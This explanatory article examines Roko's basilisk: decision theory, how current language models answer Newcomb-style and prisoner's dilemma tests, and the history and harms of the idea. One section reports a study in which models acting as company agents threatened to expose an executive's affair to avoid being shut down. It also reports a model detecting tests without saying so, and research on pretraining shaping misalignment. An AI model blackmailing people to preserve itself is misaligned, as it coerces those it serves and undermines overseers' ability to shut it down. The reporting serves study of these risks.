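Surrogate goals are a special case of what Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents interact that leave every party at least as well off, however the interaction would otherwise have gone. Suppose two AIs are competing for territory, and if neither yields, they fight and each side loses 50 units. Their owners could agree in advance to replace any fight with a symbolic one in which each side loses only 5 units, while the AIs go on deciding whether to yield exactly as before. If the AIs would have fought, each owner loses 45 fewer units,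 and if not, nothing changes. The owners can agree to this without estimating how likely a fight is.

The guarantee holds only if each AI acts exactly as before. An AI that knows a fight will mean losing only 5 units has less reason to yield, so it may fight more often. For the same reason, Guardian has to take a threat to create the file as seriously as the original threat. If the owners can't ensure that behavior stays the same, they lose the guarantee, though the change could still be worth making.

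Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and a colleague studied whether AIs would adopt such improvements without owners to arrange them. They consider programs that can read each other's code and check whether both would accept some better outcome before going through with a conflict. Under fairly mild assumptions about what the players believe, each player prefers to use a program that renegotiates in this way. The players can still disagree over which better outcome to choose. Each is guaranteed only the least it could get in any outcome where no player can do better without another doing worse.

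Designers could instead build an AI that refuses every threat. The case for this is strongest if threateners can predict the refusal, but for an AI like Guardian, the people who suffer when the policy fails had no part in choosing it. An AI that can commit to refusing threats can also make credible threats of its own, which is why Hammond and colleagues describe credible commitment as "dual-use". Their example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders could no longer order one.

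Hammond and colleagues recommend limiting the commitments AI agents may make, letting people intervene when the stakes are high, and building agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. Each of these makes both threats and refusals less believable. If a human overseer can overrule Guardian's refusal, Rival may expect her to do so once people are in danger. Hammond and colleagues also observe that some commitments are believable only if no human can interfere, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to a machine.

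The remaining option is to keep AIs away from the subject. Yudkowsky advises that any AI that is not fully independent should not think about distant superintelligences. He would add alarms that go off if the AI starts imagining how such a superintelligence might manipulate it, and at least one check that depends on a direct physical signal, such as a switch its operators can press, so that false beliefs alone could not lead to disaster. This is sensible for an AI with a narrow job, but it is harder to see how it would work for a general scientific reasoner, which might come across the subject while thinking about cosmology or reading essays like Matolcsi's, which he wrote partly so that a future AI would find it.

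Wei Dai doubts that people will solve the philosophical problems soon without help from superintelligence. He therefore wants AIs whose skill at philosophy keeps up with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' mistakes instead of going along with them. Nobody has a reliable test for that skill. People would have to judge an AI's reasoning about threats before they understood the subject themselves, and they might not be able to tell a mistaken argument for giving in from a profound one.

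## How do present AI systems respond to threats and to these decision problems?

Researchers have begun to test how today's AI systems, mostly large language models, reason about predictors, copies and blackmail, though nobody can test a superintelligence. An AI that followed CDT would have no reason to punish people for what they did before it existed, so whether these systems are moving towards or away from CDT matters for Roko's argument.

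### Which decision theory do models favour?

In November 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and his colleagues released a set of questions about situations like Newcomb's problem. Some test understanding, for instance by asking what CDT would recommend. Others ask what the model itself would do when CDT and EDT disagree. Models that understood the theories better also tended to prefer EDT's answers, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety and capability report on its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

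The researchers now call the question set DTBench. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 407 questions on understanding and 130 on attitudes. Guessing would score 40% on the understanding questions, while the attitude questions have no agreed right answer. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 answers 98% of the understanding questions correctly. If a model with a score that high rejects CDT, misunderstanding the theory is unlikely to be the reason.

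Anthropic found the same trend among its own recent models, which also moved further towards EDT when they did more computation before answering. But the trend may instead be towards logical decision theories such as functional decision theory (FDT), because the attitude questions only compare EDT with CDT, and FDT agrees with EDT on most of them.

Anthropic therefore looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, Mythos 5 concluded that FDT recommended the same answer as EDT, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT recommended the same answer as CDT, and it chose that answer 10 times. Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends, so these counts rely on Mythos 5's own reading of the theory.

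Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, fits the pattern less well. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of another Anthropic system card, the dataset's researchers discuss 17 questions on which the model did not consistently give EDT's answer. EDT and FDT agreed on 13 of these, so the model departed from both theories. FDT clearly differed from ordinary EDT on only three of the 17, in one case because the question mentioned EDT by name.

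One of the 12 cases in which Mythos 5 sided against EDT was the message about a scandal, where an evidential theorist pays $100 million because doing so is evidence of good news. Mythos 5 refused to pay, named the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares on the problem, and described refusal as the expected answer. It may have worked out the solution, remembered it, or both. Its refusal is weak evidence that a model would resist blackmail, because the message contains no threat and a causal theorist would refuse too. Mechanical blackmail would be a better test, since CDT and EDT both pay once the letter arrives and FDT usually refuses.

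*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, gives another reason to doubt that models apply a theory consistently. Seven models from different companies all said they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. The tester then reduced the possible prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth about $991 and taking both is worth about $1,010, even under EDT. Taking one box is worth more only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time.

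DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes. Grok 4 calculated roughly the same figures as DeepSeek but took only one box. The test used only a few prompts, and the tester warns that their wording may have influenced the answers. Still, Grok's answer is hard to derive from any of the theories, and may come more from how people usually discuss the famous version of the problem.

### Do models cooperate with similar models?

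A model may agree with a theory in a questionnaire without acting on it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and ran each version ten times. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

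| Model | Response as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, and always cooperated once similarity reached a level somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then less, and never at 100% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Mixed the two moves throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

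Six of the nine models therefore behaved much as an evidential decision theorist would. In their written reasoning, they often treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same move, and calculated the expected payoff from that. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like a causal decision theorist, treating the other player's move as beyond its control even when the similarity score was 100%.

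Some of these models were easy to influence with information that told them nothing about the other player. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the researchers said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to random scores. A model that cooperates because of a meaningless score is not tracking the other player's policy, which an acausal threat or trade would require it to do. Someone could exploit such a model by giving it a high score and then defecting.

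### How training could push models towards CDT

Reinforcement learning could reverse the trend away from CDT. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, and the attempts that score better become more likely in future. Mallen argues in *Reward-seekers will probably behave according to causal decision theory* that this can favour defection even between copies of the same model. He adds that a model that cares about reward might still praise EDT in a philosophical discussion if it expected to be rewarded for doing so.

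*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a research note from August 2026, describes a test of this idea. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy received 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it received 2 points and the other lost 1. The researchers collected 16 attempts at each version of the game and scored each attempt by its average payoff against the other 15.

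Suppose 12 of the 16 attempts cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperator meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, and averages about 0.47 points. A defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors, and averages 1.6. Training therefore makes defection more likely, as it would with any other mixture. If this continues until every copy defects, each gets 0 points, when each would have received 1 if they had all cooperated.

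After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to answer that CDT was the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and 2 switched the other way. The number of its answers, out of 20, that called cooperating with a copy irrational rose from 0 to 18.

The researchers deliberately made the effect easy to produce, and they think it very unlikely that companies would train models on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. More realistic training might push models much less strongly towards CDT, and developers might be able to counteract that push. For comparison, the researchers asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, and each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

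More capable models thus lean away from CDT in what they say, and several act accordingly in simple games. If a superintelligence inherited this tendency, it would be somewhat more plausible that it would care about predictions people made before it existed. But it would still gain nothing by punishing people whose expectations did not depend on its policy. The Kimi experiment also suggests that how a superintelligence makes decisions could depend on training details that nobody has settled yet.

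### Does threatening a model improve its answers?

Users have long shared tips for getting better answers from language models, including bribes and threats. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) reports a test of a social media claim that offering money helps. The researchers offered GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 between $1 and $1,000 for a perfect response, although the models could not receive or spend money.

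*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, found that polite prompts improved performance on some questions and lowered it on others. The third report in the series, published later that year, tested threats and offers of a tip, and found that neither generally made a significant difference to scores on sets of difficult questions.

Experiments on emotional language have also found small effects. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026), encouraging messages written by people raised accuracy by about 2.2%, and angry ones lowered it by about 0.1%. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that a fixed emotional opening usually changes average accuracy only slightly, and that the effect varies between tasks, models and emotions.

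These results measure the quality of a model's answers, not whether it would give in to blackmail. A model threatened with deletion for a wrong answer loses nothing by trying to answer correctly, whereas Bob has to give up $1,000 to stop Alice from carrying out her threat. To test a model in his position, researchers would have to give it something to protect, demand part of it, and vary how well the threatener could predict a refusal. The choice would also have to seem real to the model, because a model can recommend refusing in a puzzle and still pay when it is managing someone's money.

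Even then, the result might be weak evidence about how a model would respond to a threat from a distant AI. A model reads a threat in its prompt much as Bob hears one from Alice, so it does not have to work out for itself that the threatener exists or what the threatener wants.

### When models make the threats

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, tested language models acting as software agents inside fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to company email finds out that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one version, several leading models from different developers threatened to reveal the affair in most trials.

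A later rerun had a different outcome. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which is mainly about prompting models to reason through ethical problems, reports tests of models from several developers on the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario. All the models clearly refused to take part in the espionage. In the blackmail scenario, some answers reached the length limit before the model stated a decision, but the model had already rejected the harmful step in its reasoning.

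This is mildly reassuring, but the scenario had been public for some time, and newer models may recognise it. Anthropic says Mythos 5 shows significant signs of detecting when it is being tested, and that it does not always mention this. Good behaviour in a well-known test is therefore weaker evidence than good behaviour in a situation the model takes to be real.

The original study shows that a language model can produce a threat when that would help it finish a task or stay in operation. But this is ordinary blackmail, because the executive reads the threat in an email from a system that already exists. He does not need accurate expectations about anything he cannot observe. He is also alive and within the system's reach, and no rival AI is threatening him with the opposite demand.

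The study also provides little evidence on whether an AI would benefit from a policy of punishing. It tested whether models would send a threat, whereas Roko's AI has to carry one out after the target has refused. A model's choice to blackmail someone also does not show that giving in would be the target's best response. The experiment therefore does not directly support any of the five conditions in Roko's argument, though it makes ordinary extortion by AI systems more plausible.

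### Can stories about AI make themselves come true?

A story about a vengeful AI might affect a real one in a simpler way. Language models learn from text, including fiction and online arguments about AI. If much of that text describes AIs that harm people, a model might learn that AIs behave this way and do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what an AI's developers intend. It involves only ordinary cause and effect, since the model is trained on the story before it acts.

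Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, varying only the text about AI. The first version learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed, including science fiction about evil machines. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One version's documents described AIs behaving badly in difficult situations, and the other's described AIs behaving well.

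The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imagined situations. Some of these resembled situations in the artificial documents, while others came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The models chose the bad action this often:

| Text used in training | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
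|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI seems to influence how a model behaves, at least when it answers questions like these. But the additional bad examples had only a small effect. The good examples had a much larger effect, and only that effect extended to new situations.

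Companies normally train a model further before releasing it, to make it more helpful and safer. After Tice and colleagues did this to all four versions and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model that had read more about badly behaved AIs also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because the later training could correct the bad behaviour more easily. The researchers also found that some other ways of adding the bad examples did have a lasting effect.

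The topics they name include deception, flattery and seeking power, but not punishing people for past conduct. The experiment therefore does not show that stories about Roko's basilisk make an AI more likely to punish anyone. Those stories are a tiny part of what people write about AI, whereas the researchers created thousands of documents for each situation. The model was also far less capable than a superintelligence, which might examine what it had learned from stories and reject it.

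If an AI did learn from such stories to punish people who had refused to help it, it would be copying a character and would not need to calculate that the punishment would bring it more help. People who had heard the same stories might expect the punishment, but their fear would come from the stories, as the AI's conduct would, and would not depend on its decision. Changing what the AI learns would therefore protect people better than helping to create it. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of the good examples by adding them only in the last tenth of the initial training, so a developer would not have to restart training.

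## How have commentators judged the scenario, and whom has the idea harmed?

The idea had frightened at least one person before it was widely known. Roko wrote in 2010 that someone at the Singularity Institute had worried about an AI based on CEV punishing people, "to the point of having terrible nightmares", so some version of the idea must already have been circulating there.

Yudkowsky replied almost at once, partly in capital letters. He called Roko an idiot and said he was removing the post because it might give people nightmares and might give distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. He added that people should ignore acausal blackmail and leave any worthwhile acausal trade to a future Friendly AI. He then deleted the post with its comments and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. Roko came to regret the episode, and *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as saying,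 "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas."

In 2014 Yudkowsky gave a longer account on Reddit. He wrote that he had been shocked because Roko believed he had found an idea that would lead AIs to harm anyone who had it, and had promptly put it on the public internet. Yudkowsky said he had never thought Roko's own version might be right, but he had immediately thought of the many similar scenarios someone could construct and feared that one of them might get around the obvious objections. He admitted that shouting at Roko was foolish and that he should have made clear that he thought the argument was wrong.

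His 2010 comment partly supports this, since he already doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive" to do terrible things, without adding that an AI based on CEV would leave donors alone. Someone who read only that comment could reasonably conclude that the founder of LessWrong believed in the threat.

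### Was the ban a good way to handle an information hazard?

The Conversation defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, such as instructions for making a dangerous virus. A mistaken argument doesn't qualify, so Yudkowsky's main worry fits the definition only if a working variant of the argument existed and the post would have helped someone find it. Even a mistaken argument can frighten people, however, and people did have nightmares about the basilisk.

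Yudkowsky's outburst drew attention to the subject, which anyone worried about a working variant would want to avoid, because it showed every reader that an expert thought there was something dangerous to find. The ban also made calm rebuttals scarce, when anyone worried about frightened readers would want them to be easy to find. Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor, made a similar criticism in 2015. He wrote that if Roko's argument could perhaps be repaired, Yudkowsky should not have scolded Roko for it in a public thread. If it could not, Bensinger wrote, continuing to ban the subject was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards.

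Yudkowsky argued in his defence that nobody stood to gain from reading such ideas, so it did not matter how likely they were to be true. He compared publishing them to painting the deadly image on walls, as the villains do in Langford's story.

Yudkowsky's complaint about the publication holds up better than his claim that the idea could benefit nobody. If Roko had been right, the designers whose plan he wanted to change would have needed to know. But he could have told them privately, as security researchers often report a flaw to a software company before publishing it.

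The ban also made the post famous. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a mocking account of it to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The account grew into a separate article, and for several years most people learned about the argument there because users could not discuss it on LessWrong. The webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk in 2014. The musician Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video, and in 2018 Elon Musk discovered that she had already made the same pun he had thought of. According to The Conversation, this began their romance, which brought the idea into celebrity news.

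People call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that nobody hears about suppression when it works, so the well-known failures are poor evidence of how often it fails. Nobody knows how many people would have read Roko's post if Yudkowsky had left it alone.

Bostrom observed in his work on information hazards that the best response is often to act as though there were no hazard. A moderator who quietly removed a post because it had upset someone would have acted reasonably. It is much harder to defend announcing the danger in capital letters and then, for five years, preventing people from explaining why they thought there was none.

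### Did LessWrong users believe the argument?

Many people assume that LessWrong users believed Roko's argument. RationalWiki's article says that some of them take it "quite seriously", while accepting that neither the site nor Yudkowsky promotes it. David Auerbach, in a widely read article for *Slate* in July 2014, wrote that at least some members believed everything the argument required. Bensinger replied that the critics had not identified any such believers. Their main evidence was Yudkowsky's ban on discussing the argument, which they took to mean that the community accepted it. Commenters in the original discussion had mostly rejected Roko's reasoning.

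Gwern Branwen, a writer in the same community, thought that "only a few" users took the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that people who confidently described the believers did not seem to know any.

This is thin evidence too. Bensinger and Gwern were describing a community they belonged to, and anyone there who did accept the argument had good reason to keep quiet during the ban. Better figures come from 2016, when volunteers surveyed readers of LessWrong and related blogs. Of the 1,469 people who gave an opinion on whether Roko's argument was correct:

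| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75 | 5.1% |
| Yes, but its conclusions do not apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
| No | 1,055 | 71.8% |

Some of the 75 may have been joking or careless. Eight of them also said they had heard of the basilisk but did not know what it was, and a few people will agree with almost anything in an anonymous survey. But some believers may have lied or skipped the question. The second answer is hard to interpret because it could include people who think the steps follow from false premises.

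These numbers are consistent with the claim that LessWrong users broadly rejected the argument, but not with the stronger claim that nobody there accepted it. Respondents chose whether to take part and answered six years after the post, so the survey can't show what readers thought in 2010.

Bensinger also challenged the story that the institute's supporters used the basilisk to raise money. He knew of no example. In the survey, people who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the institute, but they had given about 5% of the total, roughly in proportion to their numbers.

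People who had merely worried about the basilisk were also about twice as likely to have donated, and their most common gift was $10. The survey's organiser suspected that a general concern about AI led people both to donate and to worry. That is more plausible than that they donated to avoid punishment, since $10 is far less than Roko's "100% of their disposable incomes".

### Terrifying experiment, religion or excuse?

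Auerbach's article did more than any other to spread the idea outside LessWrong. *Slate* gave it the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", though Auerbach told most readers they had nothing to fear. He thought the danger was confined to people committed to timeless decision theory, because their thinking about the AI's bargain made the AI more likely to offer it.

Auerbach's claim is about the argument itself, and it is probably mistaken, because committing to a decision theory reveals nothing about a future AI's actual policy, and the logical decision theories mostly recommend refusing such threats. He would have a point if one of these theories turned out to recommend giving in, and nobody has proved that none of them does.

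The rest of his article was about the people involved. He wrote that for Yudkowsky and many LessWrong users the singularity would bring about "the machine equivalent of God itself", and he quoted a friend who suggested that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". In the 2016 survey, autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but anxiety disorders, especially obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), raised the chance much more. Feeling anxious about an argument is also different from believing it, and a diagnosis doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

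The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the religious comparison more carefully in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Singler, 2018). She treats the reaction to Roko's post as implicit religion, a scholarly term for commitments that people regard as secular but that take a religious form. In her view, the argument draws on older religious arguments, and people who expect the singularity to arrive as a being with its own intentions are thinking along religious lines. She finds this striking in a community that openly rejects religion and hopes to perfect human reasoning.

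Roko's basilisk does resemble Pascal's wager, and the many-gods objection applies to both. But an argument with religious precursors can still be sound, so Singler's analysis, which concerns the community, does not affect whether the five conditions hold.

The religious comparison also fits the popular version of the story, in which an almighty machine rewards those who serve it, much better than it fits Roko's own. Pascal wanted people to believe in God and live accordingly, but donors could satisfy Roko's AI with money, however they felt about it. The Conversation compares the basilisk with Pascal's wager on the ground that both assume "a vengeful Almighty", although Roko's AI was supposed to punish people to get results, not out of vengeance.

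More recent critics have used the basilisk as a symbol of what the AI industry believes. One example is *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), a polemic in Defector by the journalist Albert Burneko, written just after two engineers from the AI company Anthropic said online that AI might kill everyone within about a decade. Burneko notes that people who say this mostly go on building AI. He accuses them of wanting the public to accept AI as inevitable and to debate only how to build it. He sees the same trick in the basilisk, which "makes the future into the past" because people are expected to obey a machine they could simply decide not to make.

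This reply has some force against the popular version. A person who hurries to serve a future AI because they believe it is bound to arrive has given up on a choice that people still have. But the threat would not work if the AI were inevitable, since punishing people could not then make it more likely to exist.

Most of Burneko's article is about motives, and he has less evidence for his claims about them. He acknowledges that one of the two engineers, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic. Some of those who stay may think that less careful people would build the technology without them. That reasoning treats AI as very hard to stop, which partly supports Burneko's complaint, but it doesn't involve fear of being punished by a machine.

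A related criticism came from Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, which has close ties to LessWrong. She told *The New York Times* in 2025 that people around her tended to think AI would either bring utopia or kill everybody, and that this was "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Her worry about how a belief in enormous stakes can affect a group is reasonable even if the belief is true.

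### How many people does the idea frighten?

The 2016 survey also asked for the longest time each person had spent worrying about the basilisk. The 1,518 answers were:

| Longest period of worry | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds or a minute | 535 | 35.2% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% |
| Between a day and a week | 80 | 5.3% |
| A month or longer | 13 | 0.9% |

At least a few seconds of worry were reported by 804 respondents, but only 331 said in answer to another question that they had ever felt anxious about it, so some probably counted any time they had spent thinking about it. For most people the worry passed quickly, but 13 had worried for a month or more, including four who had worried for years. Most respondents already read about such subjects for pleasure, so the figures may be a poor guide to how the idea affects someone who comes across it in a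 frightening video.

LessWrong moderator Raemon says that about once a month a new user arrives worried about Roko's basilisk or something like it. The newcomer writes a post, other users explain why the threat would not work, and the newcomer asks about a special case they did not cover. Raemon now doubts that any amount of explanation satisfies people in this state. He thinks many of them are in a loop where examining the worry keeps it going, so they would do better to get interested in something else than to reach a perfect understanding of acausal trade.

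He suggests ordinary measures: sleep, exercise (starting with a ten-minute walk if necessary), and time with friends, preferably in person or on a video call because text is less reassuring. He also recommends finding a therapist or, if that seems too hard, a self-help book based on cognitive behavioural therapy. He guesses that more than 30% of people who stay anxious about the subject for over a month have symptoms of depression or anxiety that deserve medical attention.

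All of this is the impression of one moderator, Raemon, who calls his suggestions first guesses. He says he has never watched anyone go from being very worried to not being worried, but he knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and live normal lives without fearing extortion. One reader objected that frightened people may resent being told to move on when nobody has answered their question. Raemon agreed that people can find it hard to tell whether they are fixated on something or responding sensibly to a real danger.

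Another reader, who had been thinking about acausal extortion for around ten months, said that the loop Raemon described "literally happened to me". An essay Raemon recommended as reassurance had made the subject seem scarier to this reader, who mainly feared having already thought about it in too much detail. Yudkowsky had warned of that danger in 2010. He meant to protect people, but his warning seems to have become part of what frightens them.

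The survey's finding about OCD fits this pattern. Therapists who treat the disorder often see reassurance bring brief relief and then a new doubt, which leads the person to seek reassurance again. Another proof is unlikely to help someone who has read the main objections and still cannot stop thinking about the subject. If the worry has disturbed her sleep or work for weeks, she has good reason to see a doctor or therapist, whatever she thinks of the decision theory.

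### Ziz LaSota and the Zizians

The most troubling association is with Ziz LaSota, a blogger once on the edges of the same Californian community. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that she had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. On her blog, she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would punish her if she kept trying to save the world.

That is close to the reverse of Roko's scenario. LaSota's fear is a real example of the conflict between rival AIs, and it shows how much the imagined demand can vary from person to person.

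Journalists and prosecutors have linked LaSota and people around her, often called the Zizians, to six deaths. Her lawyers say that she rejects the name and denies that the group is a cult, according to Head Topics' *Zizians Cult Linked to Six Deaths Explored in Andy Ngo's Book*, an aggregator's summary of the cases. Prosecutors have brought charges over five of the deaths:

| Who died | Whom prosecutors have charged | Response |
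|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, 2022 | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, with murder | Denied |
| Rita and Richard Zajko, December 2022 | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko, with murder | Denied |
| Curtis Lind, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder, with murder | Not guilty plea |
| David Maland, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut, with murder | Not guilty plea |

Lind was a landlord in California. Prosecutors say that Dao and Leatham tried to murder him in 2022, and that he killed Borhanian during the attack. They have nonetheless charged Dao and Leatham with her murder. Both have pleaded not guilty to trying to murder Lind. He survived, but died in a separate incident just over two years later. Michelle Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

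Maland was a US Border Patrol agent who died in a shootout after a traffic stop in Vermont. Other agents shot and killed Youngblut's companion, Felix Bauckholt, whose death is the sixth. Prosecutors say that Youngblut got out of the car and fired without warning. Youngblut's lawyers have questioned the agents' account of the lead-up, as NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) reports. In a July 2026 filing, they said that the agents had decided to remove the pair from the car by force despite already knowing that Bauckholt's visa was valid.

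Youngblut could face the death penalty. The case had its first hearing in more than a year on 28 September 2026. Keays (2026) reports in *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'* that the two sides were still exchanging evidence. The judge scheduled another hearing for 23 November.

Prosecutors have not charged LaSota over any of the deaths. She has pleaded not guilty in a federal case in Maryland for illegally possessing guns and ammunition, which carries up to 15 years in prison, according to Moise (2026) in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*. She will represent herself at trial, Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. On 24 November a judge refused to release her before the trial, calling her a danger and a flight risk. Ngo, in *Judge denies trans death cult leader's release*, an article openly hostile to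 LaSota, adds that she has no previous convictions.

None of these charges concerns Roko's basilisk, and there is no good evidence that the idea caused the violence. According to Head Topics, the group's beliefs also included an extreme form of veganism and a theory that each half of the brain holds a separate person. Even if a court found that shared beliefs had played a part in a killing, it would be very hard to separate the influence of one thought experiment from that of the group's other beliefs, its isolation, and its members' quarrels with landlords, relatives and the police. More than 1,500 people in the 2016 survey said they knew the argument, and for nearly all of them the worst reported effect was a short period of worry.
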